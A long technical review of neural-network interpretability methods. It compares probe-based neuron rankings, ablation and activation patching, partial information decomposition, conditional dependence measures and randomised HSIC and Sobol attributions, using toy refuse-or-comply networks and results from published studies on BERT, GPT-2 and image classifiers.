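Early work on language models ranked neurons by the weights of a linear probe. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced one such method for linguistic properties like parts of speech. Amjad and colleagues report that ablating the neurons the probe ranked highest harmed word tagging more than ablating the same share of low-ranked neurons. But this test measures how well a tagger can label words from the neurons' activations, and the language model itself may not use those neurons to predict words.

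Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested the two questions separately. They took the 768-neuron representations of words in M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and ranked the neurons by their relation to grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. They compared three rankings:

- *Linear* uses the size of each neuron's weights in a linear probe.
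- *Gaussian* fits normal distributions to the activations and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the resulting classifier.
- *Probeless* uses the difference between a neuron's average activations for different labels, with no classifier.

To measure how much information the top neurons encoded, they trained classifiers on those neurons alone. They did this for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and tried each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with randomly ordered or reverse-ordered neurons than the other did with the top neurons from its own ranking. A probe's accuracy on selected neurons therefore partly reflects how good the probe is. When they used the same classifier throughout, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking was best for large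 ones. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

They then changed the activations and let the model finish its computation. When they set neurons to zero, the results hardly differed between rankings. In most cases they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the predicted words. The errors that appeared were mostly common words or punctuation. Sometimes the reversed ranking did better than the original.

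Their other intervention moved the selected neurons towards the values typical of another label:

$$h_i\;\rightarrow\;h_i+\alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z')-q_i(z)\big)$$

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, qᵢ(z) is its average for words with the current label z, and qᵢ(z′) is its average for words with the new label z′. The step size αᵢ is larger for higher-ranked neurons. This intervention is closer to activation patching than zeroing is, because it changes the activations in a specific direction. A change counted as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes".

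The choice of intervention mattered enormously. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons produced a successful change in 37 per cent of predictions. Zeroing the same 50 produced none, and only 1 per cent of predictions were wrong. The table shows the success rate in layer 2 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets:

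| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

In most cases, Probeless achieved more successful changes with fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read overlaps with the information the model uses but is not identical to it. Changing the neurons that Probeless selected also caused more errors unrelated to the attribute, so many of them have other roles.

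However, the comparison favours Probeless, which ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to that same difference, so Probeless selects the neurons that the intervention will move furthest. Activation patching with a donor input could create a similar advantage, since it changes a neuron more when its activations on the two inputs differ more. A fairer test would shift each set of neurons by the same total distance.

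Unlike correlation, the Probeless score depends on a neuron's scale, which can change without affecting the model's outputs. Probeless also gives a score of 0 to the unit in the running example (Y = X²), as a linear probe does, because the unit's average activation is the same for both outputs. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how nonlinear rankings would have done.

### Removing a property

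Another test asks whether the properties that a probe reads most easily are also the ones that matter most to the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's last-layer representations to predict a linguistic property, and removed the directions that the probe used. They repeated this until a linear probe could do no better than always guess the most common label. They then checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it did so about 94 per cent of the time. All figures in the table are percentages:

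| Property | Share of most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
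| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across six properties. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.09 (p = 0.87). But six properties are too few to rule out a relation, because a rank correlation over six points must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

The result also depends on how we score the probe. The probe for types of name is 93.5 per cent accurate, but that is only 7 points better than always guessing the most common label. The probe for grammatical relations is 76 per cent accurate, which is 65 points better. If we rank the properties by this improvement, the rank correlation with the loss of word accuracy rises to 0.77.

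The damage also needs a baseline, because removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. If we measure damage relative to the random removals, the correlation is 0.52. None of these correlations is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the two rankings agree.

The results for phrase boundaries are clearer. A probe identified the starts and ends of phrases far better than chance, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends.

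### When rankings agree with one another

Researchers sometimes treat agreement between ranking methods as evidence that the neurons they rank highly are important. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six methods on BERT and two related models. They scored each method by how much its top 10, 30 and 50 neurons overlapped with those of the other methods. They chose overlap because rank correlation requires both lists to contain the same neurons, and two methods' top neurons may differ.

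Their headline finding, that ranking methods share more than 60 per cent of top neurons, holds only for some pairs. In BERT, Probeless overlapped by up to 66 per cent with a linear probe that used a mixture of two penalties on its weights. That probe overlapped by up to 64 per cent with a probe that used only one of the penalties, but a probe that used only the other overlapped with the rest by at most 29 per cent. Probeless and a method that checks whether high activations coincide with the property overlapped by at most 30 per cent, although both work directly from the activations. The Gaussian method averaged an overlap of 9 per cent with the other methods, compared with 2 per cent for a random list.

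Fan and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so these figures do not show whether the shared neurons affect the output. Methods can agree because they miss the same neurons. For instance, linear probes and differences in averages would both miss the unit in the running example, even if it is important. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can also outvote a different one that has found something new.

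They also showed why probe accuracy is a weak substitute for intervention. A classifier trained on 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons identified parts of speech with 92 per cent accuracy, while the best of the four rankings they tested this way reached 98 per cent. When many neurons carry some information about a property, a classifier can be accurate even if the ranking used to select its neurons is poor.

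### Audits by zeroing

Recent work on larger models tests rankings directly by intervention. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) looks for rows of weights that five large language models can do without. It scores the rows that feed individual neurons, sets the chosen rows to zero all at once, and checks how well the models still predict text. Attribution methods were substantially better at finding dispensable rows than rankings based on the size of the activations or weights.

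Attribution methods trace a model's output back through its computations to estimate how much each part contributed. They therefore use information about the computations that follow a neuron, which activation size and dependence measures ignore. The result shows that highly active neurons are not necessarily important, but it does not test whether neurons that vary with the output are important.

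No published study appears to have ranked a language model's units by distance correlation, HSIC or HGR and compared the ranking with activation patching. The closest evidence on nonlinear measures comes from the work on one-bit mutual information, which ablated neurons in image classifiers but did not patch them. The classifiers had at most 2,500 hidden neurons, and the work measured dependence on the true class rather than the network's own answer.

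## Why can a unit score high on dependence and low on ablation, or the reverse?

A unit can predict the output perfectly even though removing it leaves the output unchanged, either because the unit has no connection to the output or because another unit carries the same signal. The reverse can happen when a unit matters only in combination with others, so it predicts nothing alone but removing it ruins the output. Ablation also introduces errors, because the result depends on the replacement value and on how later layers respond.

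### Three small networks

In each network below, units A and B are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model either refuses or complies:

- *Unused copy*: A and B are both 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The model refuses when A > 0, and B has no connection to the output.
- *Redundancy*: A and B have the same activations as in the first network, but the model refuses when A + B > 0.
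- *Exclusive-or*: A and B are independent, and the model refuses when A × B < 0, which means that exactly one of them is 1.

| Network | Unit | MI with refusal | Outputs that change when we zero the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | A | 1 bit | 50% |
| Unused copy | B | 1 bit | 0% |
| Redundancy | A or B | 1 bit | 0% |
| Exclusive-or | A or B | 0 bits | 50% |

In the exclusive-or network, whether A is fixed at 1, fixed at −1 or zeroed, the output agrees with the original on half the inputs, which is chance. Maximal correlation, distance correlation and Gaussian CKA do no better than MI here. They are also 1 for every unit in the first two networks and 0 for every unit in the third.

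The first two networks produce the same activations and outputs on every input. Any score computed from these recordings, however good the dependence measure, is therefore the same for A in both networks. But zeroing A changes half the outputs in one network and none in the other.

Trained networks contain similar cases. The phrase boundaries that Elazar and colleagues removed from BERT resemble the unused copy, because a probe could find them but BERT predicted words almost as well without them. The fourth layer of a CIFAR-10 network that Amjad and colleagues studied was redundant. The 100 most informative of its 500 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the network did not lose its ability to classify until about 250 were removed. Amjad and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing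 each alone. Likewise, in the redundancy network, zeroing either unit alone changes no outputs, but zeroing both changes half of them.

### Unique, redundant and joint information

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information that two units have about an output into four parts. R is the redundant information, which either unit provides. U_A and U_B are unique to one unit. S is the joint or *synergistic* information, which requires both. They satisfy

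$$I(A;Y)=R+U_A,\qquad I(B;Y)=R+U_B$$

$$I(A,B;Y)=R+U_A+U_B+S$$

The first two networks have 1 bit of redundant information and nothing else, while the exclusive-or network has 1 bit of synergistic information. The MI of a single unit includes all the redundant information and none of the synergistic information, so it overstates the importance of units that copy each other and misses information that units carry only in combination.

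Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so PID also needs a definition of one of the parts. In the small networks, the choice of definition makes no difference because no part can be negative. Suppose instead that A and B are independent and the output consists of both values, so that together they provide 2 bits. The simplest definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets R to the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B each provide alone. It gives 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit, although A and B provide different information. Another definition, BROJA (named after its authors' initials), gives each unit 1 unique bit, which seems the better description.

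The number of PID parts also grows very fast, from 4 for two units to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Even without a full decomposition, n units form about 2ⁿ groups. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (Kerby, White and Moon, 2024) avoids searching them all by first clustering the inputs, then fitting a few hidden factors that account for the dependence among units within each cluster. In a digit classifier, this found sets of units that the network needed to classify one cluster accurately but that affected accuracy on the others relatively little. The method measures *total correlation*, the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. This is 1 bit for A and B in the redundancy network and 0 in the exclusive-or network, so synergy appears only if we include the output as another variable.

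Amjad and colleagues suggest using PID to rank neurons, giving little importance to those that have only redundant information, because a copy can replace the original if we adjust the outgoing weights. This rule makes sense for compressing a network that can be rewired. It would be wrong for explaining the unused-copy network as it stands, because A has only redundant information but controls every output.

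### Does conditional dependence repair the scores?

Dependence measures overrate copies because they score each unit without regard to the others. A unit's MI with the output depends only on their joint distribution, which doesn't change when a copy of the unit is added. The original therefore keeps its full score, and the copy gets the same one. The same is true of HSIC, distance correlation and maximal correlation. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, list MI and HSIC among the scores that provably fail to discount redundant variables. When they duplicated one sensor reading in data on human movement, the original and the duplicate scored 0.55 and 0.53 on MI, and 0.58 and 0.52 on HSIC. These were inputs to a model rather than neurons, but the argument applies to both.

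The top units in a ranking by MI can therefore all be copies of one signal. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) describes a standard remedy, which is to choose variables that depend strongly on the output and weakly on one another. Applied one unit at a time to the redundancy network, this method would first select A, with a score of 1 bit. B would then score 0, because its 1 bit of overlap with A is subtracted from its 1 bit of information about the output. In the exclusive-or network, both units would still score 0.

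*Conditional mutual information*, I(A; Y | B), is the average information that A adds about Y once B is known. In PID terms it equals U_A + S, so it includes synergistic information and leaves out redundant information, whereas ordinary MI does the reverse. Each unit in the exclusive-or network now correctly scores 1 bit, but every unit in the other two networks scores 0, including the one unit that controls the output of the unused-copy network.

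Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, turn conditional MI into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{2\,I(X;Y\mid Z)}{2\,I(X;Y\mid Z)+I(Z;Y)}$$

Here X is the variable being scored and Z is a small set of other variables strongly related to it. If two variables are exact copies, each scores 0 when Z contains the other. The paper acknowledges that dependence alone cannot determine which is the "original". The score did best in tests with artificial near-duplicates, and results on real data were mixed.

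Conditional MI can rank one copy above the other if they differ slightly. Suppose the model refuses whenever A is 1, and B matches A except on a random 1 per cent of inputs. Then A adds 0.08 bits of information about the output beyond what B provides, while B adds none beyond A, so conditional MI correctly ranks A higher. If the output depended on B instead, the ranking would reverse. This could be informative with real activations, because exact copies are rare, but the difference to detect is much smaller than the original 1 bit.

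The choice of Z creates a second problem. In the exclusive-or network, A and B are independent, so a search for variables strongly related to A would not select B. If Z omits B, A's conditional MI with the output is 0, the same as its ordinary MI. Conditioning on every other unit in the layer would include B, but in a large layer it would give nearly every unit a conditional MI of 0. In a layer of 4,096 units, the other 4,095 activations will usually identify the prompt, and in a deterministic model the prompt determines the output.

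Conditional MI is also harder to estimate. If the units and the output are binary, conditioning on k units splits the samples into 2ᵏ groups, and the bias from estimating probabilities from counts grows in proportion to the number of groups. With 10,000 prompts, the bias is about 0.00005 nats without conditioning and about 0.05 nats when we condition on ten units, assuming the groups are equally common.

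Another option is to average over many conditioning sets. *Shapley values*, a popular way of dividing credit, average what each unit adds over all the orders in which the units could be added. In the first two networks, a unit adds 1 bit if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In the exclusive-or network, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Every unit in all three networks gets half a bit, so the values don't distinguish redundancy from synergy. *MinShap* (2026) notes that a redundant variable, one that adds nothing once all the others are known, can still have a positive Shapley value. Its example is a chain in which the first variable affects the output only through the later ones.

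### Replaceable channels in image classifiers

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested how much redundancy matters in trained networks. They trained three image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, five times each on photographs from 100 classes. Their units were *channels*, which apply the same filter at every position in an image. They scored each channel's information about the task by its correlation with the *margin*, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They also measured how well the other channels in the same layer could reconstruct each channel's activation.

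They then removed 2,720 channels one at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. When a removal did noticeable damage, they replaced the missing channel with a reconstruction from eight other channels. This helped in 84.3 per cent of cases and undid a median of 68.7 per cent of the damage. The information was therefore largely present elsewhere in the layer, but the network did not make full use of it until the reconstruction restored it to the removed channel's position. These channels resemble A in the unused-copy network, where removing A does damage even though B carries the same signal.

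The replacement tended to undo more of the damage for channels that the other channels could reconstruct well. The rank correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the channel's task information. Among channels with similar task information, the correlation for reconstruction was 0.22, and the remaining differences in task information had no predictive value. These correlations are modest. The task score is computed from the Pearson correlation, so a nonlinear measure of task information might have predicted better, but it would still contain no information about the other channels.

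High PID redundancy is weak evidence that one channel could replace another. Under the MMI definition, the redundant information of two channels depends only on how much information each has about the output, whether or not the channels resemble each other. In the experiment's trained networks, this quantity had a rank correlation of 0.99 with task information and only about 0.05 with the overlap between channels. Redundant information under BROJA also followed task information rather than overlap, though the result was less extreme.

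When Safaai and colleagues removed many channels at once, scores based on a channel's input and its overlap with other channels worked better than task scores for choosing which to remove. Pruning with the best of these scores kept 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points more accuracy, averaged over the range of network sizes they compared. In VGG-16, however, removing the channels with the smallest weights worked better than using either kind of score.

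### The replacement value changes the result

Ablation can do damage in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, because later layers process the replacement as they would a real activation. The replacement may resemble the activation for a different input, or it may conflict with other activations in the network in a way that never occurred in training.

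The redundancy network shows how much spoofing can matter. Setting A to 0 or 1 changes no outputs, but setting it to −1 changes half of them, and copying its value from another input chosen at random changes a quarter. All these replacements delete the same information. Setting A to −1 while B is 1 creates a combination that never occurs naturally. The sum is then 0, and the model complies only because its rule happens to map 0 to compliance. Researchers call such activations *off-distribution*, and training doesn't ensure that the network responds to them sensibly.

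Spoofing can also make a unit that carries no information look important. Suppose unit C is always 1 and the model refuses when A + C > 1. C is constant, so its MI with every output is 0. But zeroing it makes the model always comply, which changes half the outputs. Replacing C with its mean changes none of them. Spoofing may partly explain why one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Amjad and colleagues tested got worse when they removed always-on neurons by setting them to zero.

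Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, who wrote *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;E\big[L\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output when the component is fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the constant a that minimizes the average L. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, which cannot be below the minimum. Any extra damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing.

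They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". Their reference was *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the component's value from the same prompt with different names. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of attention heads and processing blocks matched the reference, and how the damage compared with that of optimal ablation for the median component:

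| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, then, spoofing accounted for almost 90% of the damage from zeroing. A value from a similar prompt still carries some information about the original, so the reference is not a ground truth. It also requires suitable pairs of prompts, which are hard to construct for many behaviours. Optimal ablation doesn't need such pairs, but it requires a separate optimisation for each component and task. It also gives both units in the redundancy network a score of 0, because it still removes only one component at a time.

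How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on tests of grammar. The resulting performance drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in most models, including Llama and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, average activations were almost 0, so both methods replaced activations with nearly the same values. Many of GPT-2's averages were well away from 0. The low figure for zero ablation in the table may therefore be partly specific to GPT-2.

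A small test on Llama-3.1-8B fits this explanation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads most important for school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 per cent when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 per cent when they were replaced with mean values, a difference within the variation between runs.

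Replacing neurons' activations with activations from other text can reduce a model's accuracy far more than replacing them with constants. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 with each neuron's most common value, 49.7 with its mean and 48.0 with zero. With activations from random or machine-generated text, accuracy was between 17.9 and 27.0 per cent. In an image model, accuracy differed by no more than 1 percentage point among the three constants. The experiment did not compare rankings of neurons.

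The choice of ablation can also change which ranking method appears best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) evaluated several ways of finding important components, both by patching in activations from other inputs and by zeroing activations. Gradient-based methods that did well with patching did much worse with zeroing. Since there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, Li and Subramani repeated their main zero-ablation experiments using mean values instead. A dependence ranking that disagrees with one form of ablation could agree better with another.

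### When later layers compensate

In the redundancy network, B behaves the same whether or not we remove A. Real networks can also *self-repair*, meaning that later components change their activity to make up for the missing part. Suppose A is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the model refuses when A + D > 0, where D is a later backup unit. D stays at 0 while A is active, but if A is 0, D takes the value A would have had.

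D never varies on ordinary inputs, so every dependence measure gives it 0, and zeroing it changes no outputs. Zeroing A also changes no outputs, because D takes over, but zeroing both changes half of them. If we instead fix A at −1, D stays at 0 and the model always complies. An ablation score can therefore depend on whether the replacement value activates D.

GPT-2 small has such backup heads for the task with Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation can find them. It scored each ranking of heads by AUC, the probability that a backup head ranks above a head that isn't a backup. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each alone gave an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A conditional ranking, which accounts for the removal of other heads, gave 0.94 to 0.97 across the four replacement values tested.

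A set of components can also be nearly sufficient for a task but hardly necessary. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters retained 69.9 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers zeroed all the attention heads outside one comparison group. Zeroing the heads in that group instead lowered accuracy by only 5.6 per cent. The paper suggests redundancy as one explanation. Another is that zeroing the other heads removed some that had been interfering with the task.

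### What each score is evidence for

A high dependence score is evidence that the unit's activation can be used to predict the output on similar inputs. This may be enough for monitoring a model. In the unused-copy network, for example, either unit could be used to predict a refusal perfectly, although only A affects it.

A low ablation score is evidence that the network can produce the same output without the unit when the rest of the network is intact and the unit's value is replaced in the way tested, but the unit may still be part of how the network normally computes the output. A high ablation score is evidence that the output depends on the unit's value. If the damage remains under both mean and optimal ablation, it is more likely due to lost information than to a bad replacement value.

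Removing two units in both orders separates cases that a single ablation confuses. The table shows how many outputs change when we zero a unit first, and how many more change when we zero it after the other unit:

| Network | Unit | Zeroed first | Zeroed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | A | 50% | 50% |
| Unused copy | B | 0% | 0% |
| Redundancy | A or B | 0% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | A or B | 50% | 0% |

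A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs, too many to test routinely. Dependence between units can narrow the search for redundant partners, because copies have similar activations. It can't help find backup units that are inactive until something fails, or exclusive-or partners that are independent of each other.

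## Can a dependence measure be made causal?

A dependence measure becomes causal when the experimenter sets one of the two variables at random. In recorded data, a unit and the output may vary together because the unit affects the output or because something earlier in the network affects both. If a coin flip sets the unit's activation, nothing earlier in the network can influence it, so any dependence is an effect of the unit. HSIC and MI can be computed from the randomized data with the same formulas.

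### HSIC between random masks and an output

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, used this idea to find which regions of an image lead a classifier to its answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 7-by-7 grid of 49 regions.
2. Choose at random, with probability one half for each region, which regions to black out. Run the network on the masked image and record its score for the class of interest.
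3. Repeat this with 764 masks, or with 1,536 for a more accurate version.
4. For each region, compute HSIC between its mask entry (1 if visible, 0 if hidden) and the output.

Each sample is a masked copy of the same image, so the scores explain one answer rather than the network's behaviour over many inputs.

For the output, they used a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. For a mask entry, the kernel is 1/2 if two masks treat the region the same way and −1/2 if they don't. With these kernels, HSIC simplifies to

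$$\mathrm{HSIC}(M_i,Y)=\tfrac18\,\big\|E[\psi(Y)\mid M_i=1]-E[\psi(Y)\mid M_i=0]\big\|^2$$

where Mᵢ is the mask entry and ψ(Y) is the output's feature vector under the Gaussian kernel. The score is 0 exactly when the output has the same distribution whether the region is visible or hidden. Since it is a squared distance, it has no sign, and a region that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

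Novello and colleagues compared their method with others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. *Deletion* removes the highest-ranked parts of the image first and averages the class score along the way, so lower is better. *Insertion* adds them to a blank image, so higher is better. These are the results for the classifier ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
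| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 | 1.02 |

RISE also uses random masks, but it scores a region by the average output when the region is visible. Integrated gradients needs access to the network's internals, while the other methods need only its outputs. Among the mask-based methods, HSIC had the best deletion score and RISE had the best insertion score on all four classifiers tested. A gradient-based method had a better deletion score than HSIC on two of them. Novello and colleagues suggest that RISE's more spread-out heatmaps help its insertion score.

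The method also worked on an object detector, where it took 34 seconds per image compared with 155 for a version of RISE. In one photograph, the detector labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC scores highlighted a real cat in the corner.

The deletion and insertion tests may favour methods of this kind. *LibraGrad* (2024) excludes such methods from its comparisons because they come close to optimising the tests directly. HSIC attribution computes its scores by blacking out regions of an image, and the deletion test then removes parts of the same image. Good results show that the ranking predicts the effects of masking, but masking may not reveal how the network processes an intact image.

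Later studies have used HSIC attribution mainly as a baseline or a check. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how well people could locate the image regions that vision models rely on, using RISE heatmaps as the reference. The peaks of the HSIC heatmaps usually fell in regions that RISE also scored highly. Replacing RISE with HSIC produced a ranking of six models that had a correlation of 0.71 with the original ranking, which is not statistically significant for so few models.

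### Effects that appear only in combination

Randomisation guarantees that dependence reflects a causal effect, but two regions that interact like the units of the exclusive-or network would each still have an HSIC of 0 with the output.

Novello and colleagues therefore also score pairs. They compute HSIC between the output and two mask entries together, then subtract each entry's individual score. The difference isolates the interaction only with a suitable kernel. They tested this on a function that equals 1 when its first variable is low and exactly one of the other two is high. With ordinary Gaussian kernels, the interaction score for the first and second variables was −0.004, although it should never be negative. With a suitable kernel, the score was almost 0 for that pair and clearly positive for the second and third variables. For masks, adding 1 to each entry's kernel and multiplying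 the results gives a suitable joint kernel.

In a photograph of a puma that Novello and colleagues chose as an illustration, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Not every image has strong interactions. Scoring all 1,176 pairs of regions takes no extra runs of the network.

### Sobol indices and information flow

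*Sobol indices* are an older way of summarising randomised inputs. If the inputs are independent, the output's variance splits into a share for each input alone, a share for each pair, and so on, and the shares add up to 1. For input Xᵢ, the first-order and total indices are

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad S_i^{T}=\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

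where X₍∼ᵢ₎ stands for all the other inputs. The first-order index is the square of the correlation ratio. The total index adds every interaction that involves Xᵢ.

A first-order index detects only changes in the average output. Suppose the output is 0 when a region is hidden, and when the region is visible, the output is equally likely to be 1 or −1, depending on the other masks. The average is 0 in both cases, so the region's first-order index is 0, but its HSIC is positive because the distribution changes. The total index also detects this effect, but standard estimators need more runs. According to theory that Novello and colleagues cite, HSIC reaches a given order of error with p runs, while an efficient Sobol estimator needs p(d + 2) runs for d inputs, which is 51 times as many for 49 regions.

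*Information flow*, which Ay and Polani introduced in 2008, is MI under intervention. In the notation of *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), do(a) means that the experimenter sets A to the value a. Without other fixed variables, the definition is

$$I(A\to Y)=\sum_{a,y}p(a)\,p(y\mid do(a))\,\log\frac{p(y\mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(y\mid do(a'))}$$

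*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that replacing each do(a) in the interventional measure with an observed a gives ordinary mutual information. A conditional version of the interventional measure also fixes other variables by intervention, which reveals effects that depend on those variables.

Both measures can be applied to the three small networks from the previous section. Setting A and B to 1 or −1 by separate coin flips gives these scores:

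| Network | Unit | Information flow | Flow with the other unit fixed, average | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Unused copy | B | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy | A or B | 0.31 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Exclusive-or | A or B | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

The score of the unused copy, B, drops from 1 bit to 0. Conditional MI computed from recordings was 0 for both units of that network, but it distinguishes them once they no longer copy each other. In the redundancy network, zeroing one unit changed no outputs, but randomisation gives each unit a positive score because a unit set to −1 prevents refusal even when the other is 1.

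Randomisation changes nothing in the exclusive-or network, because A and B were already independent and nothing else affected the output. Their single scores therefore stay at 0, and only a total, conditional or joint score detects them. Similarly, *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) proves that information flow equals ordinary conditional MI in its own causal model.

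### From image regions to hidden layers

The same design works inside a network if the masks apply to activations instead of pixels. Researchers have done this mainly with *concepts*, which are directions in a layer's activations. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) approximated each activation vector in an image classifier as a sum of a few concepts with non-negative coefficients. They multiplied each coefficient by a separate random number between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activations, ran the rest of the network, and ranked the concepts by total Sobol index. On more than 100,000 images, removing the top-ranked concepts lowered the class logit faster than removing those ranked highest by TCAV, an earlier gradient-based method.

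*COCKATIEL* (2023) applied the Sobol version to text classification with the language model RoBERTa, and *FACE* (2025) used it in another method for image classifiers. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) also adapted HSIC, by switching concepts on and off at random and measuring the dependence between each switch and the output.

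They also showed that random masking has little benefit in the last hidden layer. Each logit there is a weighted sum of the activations, so removing one concept at a time already gives the best possible deletion and insertion scores. The proof requires a ranking by signed contribution, which HSIC and Sobol indices don't provide. Random masks are more useful in earlier layers, where the remaining computation is nonlinear.

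*Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, 2020) randomised neurons' activations directly. Its measure, *effective information*, is the MI between a layer's input and output when the input is replaced with maximum-entropy noise. It describes how strongly neurons influence the next layer, not the network's final output.

One could score single neurons against the final answer by masking their activations at random and computing HSIC between each mask entry and a logit. Every run would provide data on every neuron, but the effects of the other neurons would act as noise. If 4,096 neurons contributed equally and additively to the logit, each mask entry would have a correlation of 1/64 with it. A linear test with a Bonferroni correction would then need about 130,000 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a given neuron. Ablating each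 neuron separately takes 4,096 runs per input, so random masks are most useful when a few neurons have large effects or when interactions matter.

### Intrinsic contributions and shares of HSIC

Two recent methods build on Shapley values, one using causality and the other HSIC, but only the first measures causal influence. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore et al., 2025) estimates the *intrinsic causal contribution* of each input feature, which excludes whatever the feature inherits from its own causes. The paper's analogy is a relay race, in which a runner who receives the baton late and passes it on even later contributes only the extra delay.

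The method starts from a causal graph of the input features and assumes they have no hidden common causes. Each feature is a function of its causes and an independent noise term. A feature's contribution is the extra share of the output's variance that its noise term explains once some of the other noise terms are known. Saha and colleagues average this share over all orders in which the noise terms could be learned, or only over orders that put causes before effects. If the features are independent, the average over all orders gives each feature its own Sobol share plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to. With randomised units, A and B would each get one half in both the redundancy and exclusive-or networks.

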